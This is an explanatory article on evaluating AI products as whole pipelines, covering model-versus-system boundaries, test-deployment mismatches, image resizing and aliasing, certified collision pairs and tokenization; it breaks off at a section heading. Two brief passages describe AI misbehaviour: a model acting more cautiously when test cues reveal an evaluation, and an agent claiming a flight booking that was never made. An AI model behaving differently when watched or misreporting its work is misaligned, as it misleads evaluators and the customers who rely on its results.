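# Evaluating AI systems as whole pipelines rather than as isolated models

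## The model, the system around it, and what an evaluation tests

An AI evaluation is a test that feeds inputs to an AI model, or to a product that contains one, and scores the outputs. Developers, buyers and regulators use the scores to judge whether a product is safe and good enough for its purpose. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, points out that much evaluation research has looked at models, while people use those models inside applications. Whole-pipeline evaluation tests the application, meaning the model together with the software that processes its inputs and outputs.

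### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a customer photographs the back of a medicine box and asks a pharmacy chain's assistant whether two of the tablets are safe with ibuprofen. The photo is 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high. Large pictures cost more to process, so the assistant's software shrinks this one to a quarter of its width and height. Letters that were 24 pixels high are now six, and the line with the maximum dose may be illegible. Shrinking can also make different fine patterns look the same, which engineers call aliasing.

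The question takes another route. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words, and replaces each with a number. Software then sets the message into a chat template, a fixed format whose special marker tokens show where the customer's turn begins and where the assistant's turn should start. In front of the message goes the system prompt. These are the pharmacy's own instructions, which the customer does not see: stay with products the chain sells, say, and send anyone who mentions an overdose to a pharmacist. (Many programs build the template first and tokenize the finished text. The ingredients are the same.)

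The model first runs at this point. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The first output is a request to look up the product in a database of drug interactions. A scaffold (software that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools or divides its task) carries out the lookup, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The second output is an answer, which a filter checks and may block or replace with a stock sentence about consulting a pharmacist. Whatever is left appears on the customer's phone.

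The model in this example is the part that computes the probabilities. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a contemporary model as trained parameters (the numbers that training produced) and their architecture (the specification of how to compute with them). The system is the model together with every component that handles its inputs, outputs and actions in use, so here it includes the resizer, the tokenizer, the template, the system prompt, the scaffold with its database, and the filter. The pipeline is the sequence of stages that data pass through from the customer's input to the system's answer or action.

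A configuration is one choice of model, settings and components for every stage. Configurations multiply fast, even when the model stays the same. With three picture sizes, two system prompts, and the database and filter each on or off, the pharmacy has 24 configurations.

Testers often work with the bare model, meaning the trained model called directly, without the product around it. The term is a slight exaggeration, since even a direct call passes through a tokenizer and usually a template, and the company serving the model may add its own safeguards.

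### The system and the test as compositions

Each stage takes something in and passes something on, so it is a function in the mathematical sense, and a pipeline is a composition of functions. The sign ∘ joins them and reads from right to left: in g ∘ h, h acts first and g acts on its result. The pharmacy assistant is then

system = filter ∘ scaffold[model] ∘ template ∘ tokenize ∘ resize

The resizer passes the question on unchanged, and the tokenizer does the same with the picture. The square brackets mean that the scaffold may call the model any number of times before it passes anything to the filter. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same input can lead to different answers. A statement about the system's safety is therefore about how often something happens.

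*Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), an audit of AI housing recommendations, explains that products such as ChatGPT with browsing interpret the query, retrieve documents, re-rank them and generate text, and that an audit of the product measures all those stages together.

Now take a test of whether the pharmacy's model knows about drug interactions. The items are typed multiple-choice questions, and for each item

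test = grade ∘ parse ∘ model ∘ template′ ∘ tokenize

The mark on template′ shows that the tester's format and instructions differ from the pharmacy's. The parser searches the model's reply for a letter from A to D. The grader compares that letter with the correct answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Over n items x₁ to xₙ, the reported score is the average:

score = (1/n) · Σ test(xᵢ)

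Measurement engineers would call the series of elements from test item to score a measuring chain, and the model is only one of its elements.

The term "harness" can be confusing because it refers to two different pieces of software. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the evaluation harness, which supplies tasks, records what happens and computes the grades, from the agent harness, which is another name for the scaffold. Customers use only the agent harness. The result of an evaluation also depends on what the grader checks. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight but the airline's database holds no reservation, a grader that reads only the agent's text will pass it, while one that queries the database will not.

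### Three kinds of mismatch

The test and the system use the same tokenizer and model. Beyond those, the test can omit a stage that the system has, include it in a different form, or add a stage that the system lacks.

The test leaves out the pharmacy's filter. If researchers send the bare model 100 requests for dangerous advice and it complies with ten, they will report a compliance rate of ten per cent. The filter might have stopped eight of those answers, so the system looks less safe than it is. Leaving out the resizer has the opposite effect, because the model is tested on a sharp picture or a typed copy of the label, while the customer's assistant receives a blurred picture.

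Testing a product without its tools can also make it look safer than it is. Singapore AISI gives examples of the same fault in increasingly capable systems. A general-purpose model makes up a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot makes up a refund policy, and a more autonomous agent pays out the wrong refund. A question-and-answer test cannot detect the wrong payment because it gives the system no way to pay refunds.

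Such errors can cancel each other out. Suppose the filter would stop eight of the ten dangerous answers and the tools would lead to eight new ones. The rate of dangerous answers is then ten per cent in both the test and the product, but the requests and the causes differ. The match is a coincidence, and it will end as soon as the pharmacy changes either component.

A stage that is present but different is harder to notice than a missing one, because a checklist will show it as covered. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to record the prompt format, the settings for random sampling, whether safeguards are on, and which company serves the model. Two providers can offer the same underlying model with different limits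 on text length or different numerical precision for its parameters, which may materially change its capabilities. Bugs and badly set up chat templates can also degrade a model in ways that are hard to detect from overall scores.

The error can make the assistant look safer or less safe than it is. If the tester's system prompt urges caution on medical questions and the pharmacy's prompt asks only for short answers, the assistant may look safer than it is. If the prompts were swapped, it may look less safe. The effect of an error also depends on what the test is for. A faulty template may make a model fail at chemistry problems it could otherwise solve. That failure understates the product's quality in a test of usefulness, but overstates its safety in a test of whether the model could help someone make a poison.

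An evaluation also depends on stages that customers never encounter, such as the parser and the grader. If the parser expects a single letter and the model writes "the second option", the parser finds no answer and the grader marks the response wrong, even if it is right. Refusal tests that search for stock phrases such as "I can't help" can make similar errors. They make the system look safer than it is when they count a reply as a refusal because it opens with that phrase, even though it goes on to give the dangerous dose. They can also make the system look less safe than it is by counting a clear refusal as compliance because it is worded differently.

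Task instructions can also be faulty. Anthropic describes coding tasks that ask for a script without specifying a file path, while the tests assume a particular one, so an agent can follow the instructions and still fail. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, call such problems "silent failure modes" of the evaluation pipeline. Test items may also contain cues that suggest a test, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may behave differently in response. If the model becomes more cautious, the product will appear safer in testing than it is in use.

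### Where official and academic sources draw the line

*An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tries to give AI researchers, software engineers and policy specialists a shared vocabulary. It defines evaluation as any assessment against specific criteria, whether or not the assessor runs the software, while testing always involves running it. The definitions of model evaluation and system evaluation have nearly the same wording apart from what is being evaluated, except that system evaluation also includes assessing risks and impacts.

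The taxonomy by Xia, Zhu and colleagues separates component-level from system-level evaluation. At the component level, evaluators separately examine the data, the model, the guardrails and ordinary software such as the user interface. At the system level, they examine how the parts work together, and how tools, guardrails and users change what the model alone could do. Xia, Zhu and colleagues use "accuracy" mainly for how well a model or system completes its tasks, and "correctness" for whether the whole system does what its specification and users require. In their example, a self-driving car is not safe just because its model scores well at recognising objects during parking, since the car must also steer precisely and avoid obstacles. Their component-level scheme leaves out the integration of AI and non-AI parts, such as the pharmacy's model and its resizer, even though they call this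 integration critical.

Other sources put the boundary elsewhere. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, separates evaluations of a model's outputs from "contextual" evaluations of what happens when people or other systems use those outputs. It places attempts to break through a model's safeguards in the contextual group. The International Network's guidance covers models and excludes both agents and tests of safeguards. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards institute, announces draft guidance that also covers agent systems, although its title refers to "language models".

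Sun and colleagues give the most exact test of what belongs to the model. They include any component of the system that consists of trained parameters, plus the architecture, because parameters cannot compute anything without it. Weights and small trained adapters attached to them therefore count as part of the model, while system prompts, temperature settings (which control the randomness of the output) and retrieval databases do not. Filters are harder to place because many are trained classifiers. Sun and colleagues count them as part of a model "in some cases" when summarizing the test, but treat them as parts of the system in their legal discussion. They do not list the tokenizer, which is also hard to place because its vocabulary usually comes from data, as weights do, but a separate program applies it before the network runs.

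European law draws a similar boundary. Under Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, which Sun and colleagues quote, models are essential components of systems, but a model becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. By the same reasoning, the European Commission considers an AI agent typically to be a system, because it usually has an interface. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU's code for general-purpose AI, addresses providers of models, not AI systems, but Sun and colleagues note that its list of suitable safeguards includes input and output filters. Companies also use the labels inconsistently. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes product-level safety filters.

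### When a result carries over

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C). M is the model's weights, S is what surrounds them (prompt, memory, retrieval, interface, tools), and C is the context (the users, the task and the human oversight). This formula does not depend on where a statute puts the boundary between model and system. The paper describes two hypothetical clinical assistants with identical weights. One sends a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first response. The other has to ask for the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The two behave differently although M is the same, so no test of M alone can tell them apart.

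This means that B cannot be inferred from M in general. But a test of M does identify B if S and C stay fixed or don't affect the property being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that deployment typically meets neither condition. This empirical claim may well be true of some stages and properties and false of others. For example, a resizer cannot affect a request that contains no picture.

*The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) puts the consequence in practical terms: a product may inherit a risk from its model, but it does not automatically inherit the conclusion that the model is safe. Evaluators disagree about whether to test the model or the product, and the disagreement turns largely on one question: when does a result for a bare model hold for a system built on it? For a rate of harmful answers, the condition is

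| rate(system) − rate(test) | ≤ ε

where rate(system) is the share of harmful answers over the requests that customers actually send, rate(test) is the share that the evaluation reports, and ε is the largest error that the decision at hand can tolerate. A pharmacy that will accept one harmful answer in a thousand needs a far smaller ε than a developer who only wants to know which of two models is the more careful.

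## Image resizing and aliasing

The pharmacy assistant's resizer keeps only one pixel in sixteen. This blurs small print and may also turn a fine pattern into a coarser one that isn't on the medicine box. Sampling theory, which engineers originally developed for sound and radio signals, explains why. An evaluator can use the same theory to work out when resizing will make two different pictures identical before they reach the model.

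### Sampling and folding

A digital picture is a grid of samples, each recording the brightness at one spot. The frequency of a striped pattern measures how fine its stripes are, in cycles per pixel, where a cycle is one light stripe plus one dark one. Stripes that repeat every ten pixels have a frequency of 0.1. The finest stripes a grid can hold alternate between light and dark with each column, so their frequency is 0.5.

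By the sampling theorem, samples determine a signal completely if the sampling rate is more than twice the highest frequency in the signal. For images, the horizontal and vertical sampling rates must each exceed twice the highest frequency in that direction, according to a University of Rochester lecture.

Now halve a picture in the crudest way, by keeping every second pixel. The new grid has one sample for every two old pixels, so it can carry only frequencies below 0.25 cycles per old pixel. Stripes at 0.4 are too fine for it. From one surviving pixel to the next, the stripes advance by 0.8 of a cycle, which ends at the same point as going back by 0.2. The samples are the same either way, so the stripes reappear at 0.2 cycles per new pixel. If m counts the new pixels,

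cos(2π · 0.4 · 2m) = cos(2π · 0.8m) = cos(2πm − 2π · 0.2m) = cos(2π · 0.2m)

where the last step holds because m is a whole number. Here are the grey levels for two sets of stripes, both swinging 100 levels either side of a mid-grey of 128:

| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes at 0.4 | 228 | 47 | 159 | 159 | 47 | 228 | 47 | 159 | 159 | 47 |
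| Stripes at 0.1 | 228 | 209 | 159 | 97 | 47 | 28 | 47 | 97 | 159 | 209 |

The pictures differ in every odd column and nowhere else, so once those columns are gone, nobody can tell which picture was the original. The fine stripes now look four times as wide as before.

Engineers call this folding, because frequencies above the new limit land as far below it as they were above. With a limit of 0.25, a frequency of 0.4 lands on 0.1 and a frequency of 0.5 lands on zero, which is a flat tone. Whether that tone is light or dark depends on which columns survive. In *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) used two common image libraries to shrink a specially made picture from six by six pixels to three by three by copying the nearest pixel. Pillow returned solid black and OpenCV returned solid white, because the two libraries round pixel positions differently.

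### Filtering before shrinking

The remedy is to blur the picture first, which removes the frequencies that the new grid cannot carry. Averaging each pair of neighbouring pixels is the simplest way. It cuts the swing of the 0.4 stripes from 100 grey levels to 31 and leaves the 0.1 stripes at 95, so the false stripes are fainter but still there. Bicubic resizing, a standard choice, does better. To halve a picture it computes each new pixel from eight old ones in a row, with the weights

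(−3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9, −3) / 256

These add up to 1, so an even area keeps its brightness. They multiply the swing of stripes at frequency f by

H(f) = (2/256) · [111 cos(πf) + 29 cos(3πf) − 9 cos(5πf) − 3 cos(7πf)]

which is about 0.03 at f = 0.4 and 0.97 at f = 0.1. The false stripes have almost gone, and the real ones have hardly changed.

The weights come from a smooth curve K with a tall hump in the middle and a shallow dip on each side. For a reduction to a fraction s of the original size, where 1/s is a whole number, Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, gives them as

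k[m] = s · K( s(m + ½(1/s − 1)) )

With s = ½, this takes the curve's values at distances of 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 from its centre and halves them. For example, K(0.25) is 0.8672, and half of that is 111/256. The factor s inside K stretches the curve, so the filter covers more old pixels as the reduction gets larger.

Some software does not widen the filter when it shrinks an image. If the image is shrunk eightfold in each dimension, each new pixel covers 64 old ones, but a fixed-width bilinear filter reads only four of them, so the result is close to keeping every eighth pixel. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) shrank a drawing of a circle eightfold with several libraries. Pillow, which widened its filters, produced a smooth line, while OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch, at their default settings of the time, produced badly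 aliased ones.

A good filter replaces the fine stripes with an even grey. The detail is lost, but a careful model can reply that it cannot tell what was there. If the stripes are aliased instead, the small picture shows a false pattern, and a model that reads it perfectly will still give the wrong answer.

### Loss of detail in current services

Plain loss is easy to find in commercial products. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, worked out what seven vision-language models (models that take pictures as well as text) receive when a user uploads a large image. For a photo the size of the pharmacy customer's, 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, they report:

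| Models | Setting | Picture the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | current limit | 2,212 × 1,659 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | older, smaller limit | 1,270 × 952 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.8 Flash | default | about 2,300 pixels on the long side (estimated) |
| GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol | default | 4,000 × 3,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol | "high" | 1,824 × 1,368 |
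| Qwen3.8-27B | host's default | 4,000 × 3,008 |

OpenAI's default setting keeps the full image but rejects very large ones. For example, a photo of 7,680 by 4,320 pixels returns an error, and the model never runs. The "high" setting, despite its name, passes fewer pixels to the model than the default does.

Vohra and Xu then tested how small text could be for the models to read it. Each image showed a random five-character code on a plain grey background, in one of ten sizes, with a red ring around it to make it easy to find. They defined the readable size as the letter height at which a model reads half the codes correctly. On a background 1,024 pixels wide, every model had a readable size of six pixels or less. On a background 8,000 pixels wide, Sonnet 5.5 needed 12 pixels at the current limit and 21 at the older one.

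If shrinking were the only cause, the readable size should be 1.74 times larger under the older limit, which keeps 1.74 times fewer pixels per side. On the largest background, the measured factors were 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. On the next largest, they were about 1.55, so shrinking explains the results well but not completely. Qwen's readable size also grew from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across three backgrounds that its host did not shrink.

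By these figures, the pharmacy's own resizer does more harm than the services after it. Letters 24 pixels high would reach Claude at about 13 pixels if the pharmacy sent the original photo. After the pharmacy's reduction, they are six pixels high, which is near the limit of legibility even for crisp black codes on a white label.

Vohra and Xu tested real scenes with 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photos. Sending each photo as an overview plus up to nine enlarged tiles raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points for the Claude and Gemini models. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 83.7% because the tiles avoided the rejections, which the study counted as wrong answers. Every question included the option that the image did not show enough detail. When a detail had been lost, Claude and Gemini chose that option about half the time. Gemini gave a confident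 wrong answer in 43% to 48% of all cases with a lost detail, and Claude did so in 5% to 9%. Two products that lose similar detail in resizing can therefore pose quite different risks to a customer who asks about a maximum dose.

Resizing can also hide a weakness from the tester. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) examined how far vision-language models rely on an image as it gets less clear. Three older open models, LLaVA-1.5, BakLLaVA and InstructBLIP, shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels. When the researchers blurred the full-size pictures or added noise to them, the rate at which the image decided the answer barely changed. When they applied the same levels of blur and noise after the resize, the rate fell to between 0.34 and 0.37 at the strongest blur. Both runs used the same items and code. A tester who tried only the first version would have wrongly concluded that these models were robust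 to blur, because resizing had removed most of it.

### Two pictures that become one

Folding and loss usually leave two pictures similar after shrinking, but the pictures can also end up identical, even with a good filter. A little arithmetic with the bicubic weights above gives an example.

Take four neighbouring columns of pixels and change their brightness by 1, −3, 3 and −1. When the software halves the picture, it slides its eight weights along in steps of two columns. If the pattern starts on the right column, the weights can overlap it in five ways:

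| Weights that fall on the pattern | Effect on the new pixel, in 256ths |
|---|---|
| the last two | (−9)(1) + (−3)(−3) = −9 + 9 = 0 |
| the last four | (111)(1) + (29)(−3) + (−9)(3) + (−3)(−1) = 111 − 87 − 27 + 3 = 0 |
| the middle four | (29)(1) + (111)(−3) + (111)(3) + (29)(−1) = 29 − 333 + 333 − 29 = 0 |
| the first four | (−3)(1) + (−9)(−3) + (29)(3) + (111)(−1) = −3 + 27 + 87 − 111 = 0 |
| the first two | (−3)(3) + (−9)(−1) = −9 + 9 = 0 |

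Every sum is zero, so the pattern leaves no trace in the small picture. Multiplying the pattern by any number keeps the sums at zero. Twenty times the pattern is (20, −60, 60, −20), and adding it to an even grey of 128 gives columns of 148, 68, 188 and 108. A person looking at the full-size picture sees strong stripes. The new pixel whose middle weights cover them comes out as

[ −24 · 128 + 29 · (148 + 108) + 111 · (68 + 188) ] / 256 = 32,768 / 256 = 128

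and its neighbours come out as 128 too. The software shrinks the picture horizontally first, so the vertical step that follows also receives plain grey.

The pattern has to start at the right column. If it starts one column further along, the sums include 126 and −126, and at twenty times strength some pixels in the resized image change by about ten grey levels. A collision like this is specific to a particular filter, resizing ratio and alignment.

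### Certified pairs

In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) used this arithmetic to build a measurement tool called AliasForge. The program takes a picture and a pattern that the resizer reduces to zero, and makes two versions of the picture that have different correct answers to the same question. In the basic design, one version shows two horizontal bands of fine stripes and the other shows three. The program runs both versions through the model's preprocessing and compares cryptographic fingerprints of all the output, including the pixel array and its shape data. If the fingerprints match, the two pictures are a certified pair.

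The researchers wanted to solve a common problem in marking a model's answers about images. People write the answer key from the full-size image, but the model gets a processed version. When it answers wrongly, it may have reasoned badly about a detail it received, or processing may have removed the detail. Its output looks much the same in both cases. Cakiroglu and colleagues cite an audit that attributed 86.9% of a strong model's errors in visual mathematics to perception, but the audit relied on a judge model that could not check what visual information the strong model had received.

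For a certified pair the cause is certain, by a theorem that applies a general rule about information. The rule is the data-processing inequality. If an answer Y depends on an original X only through an intermediate result Z, then

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Later processing can discard information about the original but cannot add any. Let X be the choice between the two members of a certified pair, and Z the model's input. Z is the same for both members, so it reveals nothing about X, and neither does any answer computed from it.

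The score follows directly. Suppose the model has to accept or reject the statement "there are two bands", which is true of the first picture and false of the second. It accepts with probability p₀ on the first and p₁ on the second, so its average accuracy on the pair is

½ (p₀ + 1 − p₁)

When the inputs are identical, p₀ equals p₁ and accuracy is exactly one half. Longer reasoning, voting over many attempts, or an instruction to look again cannot change this. Only new information from the original picture, such as an enlarged crop, can help. If a fraction κ of a test consists of certified pairs, no model can score above 1 − κ/2. For example, if one pair in ten is certified, the maximum score is 95%.

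The theorem has two conditions. Both images in the colliding pair must be submitted with the same question and settings, and every step after the collision must depend on the image only through the shared result. A product that also sends the model a full-size copy by another route violates the second condition.

A collision requires the two inputs to be identical, because if they differ by even one value, some possible model could tell them apart. An accuracy near one half does not prove a collision. In one set of controls, where the software did not shrink the pictures, the model received different inputs but failed to use the difference, and its accuracy lay between 0.4975 and 0.5028.

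Cakiroglu and colleagues tried the construction on three models:

| Model | Resizing | Certified pairs | Difference in the model's raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | half size | 15 of 15 | zero for all 8 pairs measured |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | half size | 10 of 10 | zero for all 10 pairs |
| VisualPRM-8B | nine tiles at half size and a thumbnail at one sixth | 20 of 20 | no usable scores |

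VisualPRM-8B was the hardest case because one pattern had to vanish under both reductions. None of the 147 controls produced a match. In 45, the researchers used patterns that the resizer does not send to zero, and in 30 they skipped the shrinking. For the other 72, they found a vanishing pattern in ordinary decimal arithmetic and rounded it to whole grey levels. About 1% of the output values then differed, some 6,000 per picture, so approximate calculation is not enough. The construction also worked on the preprocessing software of four other models, in all 24 attempts.

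The researchers then audited 20 configurations of bicubic resizing from published models, without running the models. The construction works for the 17 that shrink images by a whole-number factor (two, three, four or six). It is impossible for the other three, which shrink them by a factor of 1.5 or 2.5. In principle, every such resizer has a pattern that vanishes, but an ordinary image has only 256 grey levels, so no change can exceed 255. For bicubic reduction by a factor of 1.5, at least one entry of the pattern would have to exceed 10 billion. Four of the 20 configurations use image sizes that differ from the software's defaults, so their results don't apply to the default products.

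Changing the filter does not remove the problem altogether. Lanczos resizing, which uses a longer filter, rules out patterns that vanish on any background when an image is shrunk by a factor of two, but allows them at factors of six and eight. Even where such patterns are ruled out, resizers round their results to whole grey levels, which could make particular pictures identical after resizing.

The study gives little reason to expect exact collisions in ordinary customer photos. None of the 200 benchmark images had a native size that led to a whole-number reduction. After resizing them all to 896 by 896 pixels to make them eligible, the researchers obtained 48 certified pairs at the strength used above, but the marks were clearly legible in only eight. JPEG compression before the images reach the model invalidates a certificate unless the pictures are checked again after decoding. Cakiroglu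 and colleagues did not estimate how many natural errors come from information lost in preprocessing. They tested whether a score computed from the processed image could show when a model should spend more effort on a question. On 1,280 natural items, using the score raised accuracy by 0.001 over spending no extra effort, with a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.009.

Certified pairs are therefore useful as test material because the cause of failure is known. If a product responds to such a pair by reasoning for longer, an evaluator can prove that it is wasting money. For ordinary test items, an evaluator can do a simpler check by saving the picture that the model receives and seeing whether a person can answer the question from it. Resizing can also make a model detect something in a picture that a person looking at the original did not see.

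### What a change of resizer does to a score

The early evidence that resizing can distort an evaluation comes from research on image generators. Researchers commonly scored these with the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. A network called Inception, trained to classify photos, turns each picture into a list of numbers. For each set, the evaluator computes the mean of these lists, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together. With hats for the generated set,

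FID = ‖μ − μ̂‖² + Tr( Σ + Σ̂ − 2(ΣΣ̂)^½ )

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower is better, and two identical sets score zero. The Inception network takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, so the measuring chain contains a resizer.

Parmar and colleagues changed only that resizer. They used face photos of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and faces from StyleGAN2, a leading generator at the time.

| Resizer | Does the filter widen? | Real photos, against the same photos resized by Pillow bicubic | StyleGAN2 faces, against real photos resized by Pillow bicubic | StyleGAN2 faces and real photos, both with this resizer |
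|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bicubic | yes | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Pillow bilinear | yes | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | no | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | no | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| nearest pixel | no filter | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

The third column compares the same photos with themselves, with no generator involved, and they differ by up to 7.43. Recent generators on this dataset typically differed from one another by less than 1. The mixed comparison in the fourth column could easily happen because research groups shared precomputed numbers for the real photos and processed their own generated pictures with whatever library they had.

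Using one resizer throughout removes most of the discrepancy, but in the last column the crudest method gives StyleGAN2 its best score. Parmar and colleagues conclude that proper filtering keeps more of the original information and so makes FID more sensitive to the differences between real and generated faces. A pipeline that resizes all images the same way can therefore still miss some of those differences if its resizer is crude. They also showed that the choice of resizer can change which of several models, or which saved stage of one model's training, scores best.

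File compression had similar effects. Saving real face photos of 256 by 256 pixels as JPEG files at Pillow's default quality produced an FID of about 21 against the uncompressed originals, though the two sets looked alike. For a generator trained on JPEG photos of churches, compressing the output improved the FID from 4.00 to 3.48 without any change to the generator.

Resizing test images differently from training images can lower a classifier's accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photos resized with Pillow's bilinear method. It labelled 76.6% of test photos correctly when they were resized the same way, 75.3% with OpenCV's bilinear method, 74.1% with OpenCV's bicubic method, and 72.1% with OpenCV's nearest-pixel copying. Such a mismatch arises when a company trains a model with one library and installs it on a device that does not support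 that library.

A mismatch can also raise the score. When Wang and colleagues switched a ready-made ResNet-50, also trained with Pillow's bilinear method, to OpenCV's version, its accuracy rose from 77.4% to 78.0%. An evaluator therefore cannot apply a standard correction for a change of library and has to run the test again. Training with randomly chosen resizers kept accuracy between 75.8% and 76.4% across all six methods tested.

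### Resizing more than once

Photos often pass through more than one resizer. A phone may shrink the picture before uploading it, the pharmacy's software may shrink it again, and the model's provider may shrink it a third time. With bicubic filtering, halving a picture twice gives a different result from reducing it directly to a quarter, because the direct reduction computes each new pixel from 16 old ones in a row, while two halvings use 22.

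Shocher audited this in October 2026. The study took 50 photographs cropped to 2,047 by 2,047 pixels and reduced them to 255 by 255, either directly or in up to five steps, always comparing a library with itself. Two small classifiers then labelled the results. The figures below come from a five-step run with three crops of each reduced photo. They show how often the label differed from the one for the direct reduction, and how often random noise of the same overall size changed it:

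| Resizer | ResNet-18: steps | ResNet-18: noise | MobileNetV3-Small: steps | MobileNetV3-Small: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow Lanczos | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Pillow bicubic | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 10.4% |
| Pillow bilinear | 16.7% | 19.6% | 16.0% | 37.6% |
| OpenCV area | 20.7% | 27.8% | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| OpenCV bicubic | 28.7% | 39.3% | 38.7% | 48.9% |
| scikit-image cubic | 34.0% | 49.6% | 44.0% | 55.1% |

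The audit used no correct labels and did not measure accuracy, so its figures do not rank the libraries by quality. A low figure means only that the direct and stepwise routes gave similar results. Noise of the same size often changed as many labels or more, so the classifiers are not especially sensitive to resizing in steps. OpenCV's bicubic filter also has a fixed width, so its direct reduction is itself prone to aliasing and is a doubtful reference. The audit does show that "resized with OpenCV to 255 pixels" does not fully describe what a tester did, which is why it makes sense to record the whole route along with the score.

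### When one pixel changes the layout

Some newer models choose a layout to suit each image's dimensions, for example by cutting a large image into tiles, instead of shrinking every image to one size. The layout can switch abruptly at certain sizes. In *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of images that differed by one pixel in height or width. They compared pairs in which that pixel switched the model to another layout with nearby control pairs in which it did not. Across seven models and four sets of questions, the switch increased how often answers changed between right and wrong by an average of 5.59 percentage points. In one case, a one-pixel difference in height cut the number of tiles from four to two, and the answer to a question about a player's number changed from "24" to "1".

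Crossing a boundary changes both the pixels and the layout, so Lin and colleagues also varied each while holding the other fixed. In all four model families they tested this way, changing the layout flipped more answers than changing the pixels, by 3.56 to 7.93 points. This layout effect is different from both folding and plain loss of detail. In 59.3% of 300 errors caused by the layout, the model could still read out the correct information from the same visual input when told what to read. One of the models, LLaVA-NeXT, seemed to rely less on the relevant part of the picture when the layout led to an error. Blocking its access to that part changed 82.1% of answers under the layout that had worked, but only 38.5% under the layout that had failed, after correcting for the disruption that blocking itself causes.

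People would not notice most of these changes. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026), a test of ten vision-language models, had reviewers check pictures that were padded or resized with bicubic interpolation. The reviewers judged that padding preserved the content and that resizing sometimes added a mild blur but rarely changed anything relevant to the task. The original picture's size had no consistent effect on whether a model kept its correct answers, but for seven of the ten models, wrong answers appeared more likely to change when the original was small.

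Lin and colleagues found that answers became more consistent when both pictures in a pair used the same layout. Always choosing the layout with more tiles also raised accuracy by 3.0 points for MiniCPM-V-4.5, but gave the model 38% more visual input to process. For Qwen3-VL-8B, forcing a common layout slightly lowered accuracy whichever layout they chose. An evaluator who first resizes every test picture to the same dimensions would fix the layout in much the same way, and could miss the instability that customers encounter when they upload photos of different shapes.

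## Tokenization

The pharmacy customer's typed question reaches the model only as a list of token numbers. Unlike a resizer, a modern tokenizer normally keeps different inputs distinct, although other software that handles the text can make them identical. However, the way the tokenizer splits text can skew the model's predictions, and some of its tokens may stand for strings that never appeared in the model's training data.

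### Byte-pair encoding

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding, or BPE. Before they train the model, developers run a program on a sample of text to produce a list of merge rules. The program starts from single characters, or from bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text. It finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often, joins them into a new token, and repeats. Suppose the sample contains "dose" five times, "doses" three times, "nose" twice and "set" once:

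| Step | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s + e | 11 | se |
| 2 | o + se | 10 | ose |
| 3 | d + ose | 8 | dose |
| 4 | dose + s | 3 | doses |

To encode new text, the tokenizer applies these rules in the same order. Here is "overdoses":

| Rule applied | Result |
|---|---|
| none | o, v, e, r, d, o, s, e, s |
| s + e | o, v, e, r, d, o, se, s |
| o + se | o, v, e, r, d, ose, s |
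| d + ose | o, v, e, r, dose, s |
| dose + s | o, v, e, r, doses |

The nine letters have become five tokens, each with its own numeric ID in the vocabulary. Real vocabularies are much larger. Mistral-7B's has 32,000 tokens, and that of OpenAI's *gpt-oss* has 201,088, according to its model card.

BPE keeps its intermediate pieces. After "ose" is merged into "dose", it stays in the vocabulary, although the tokenizer then uses it only for words like "nose". Most tokenizers also cut text into chunks before merging and attach each space to the word after it, so "dose" at the start of a line and "dose" after a space are different tokens.

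### Which steps lose information

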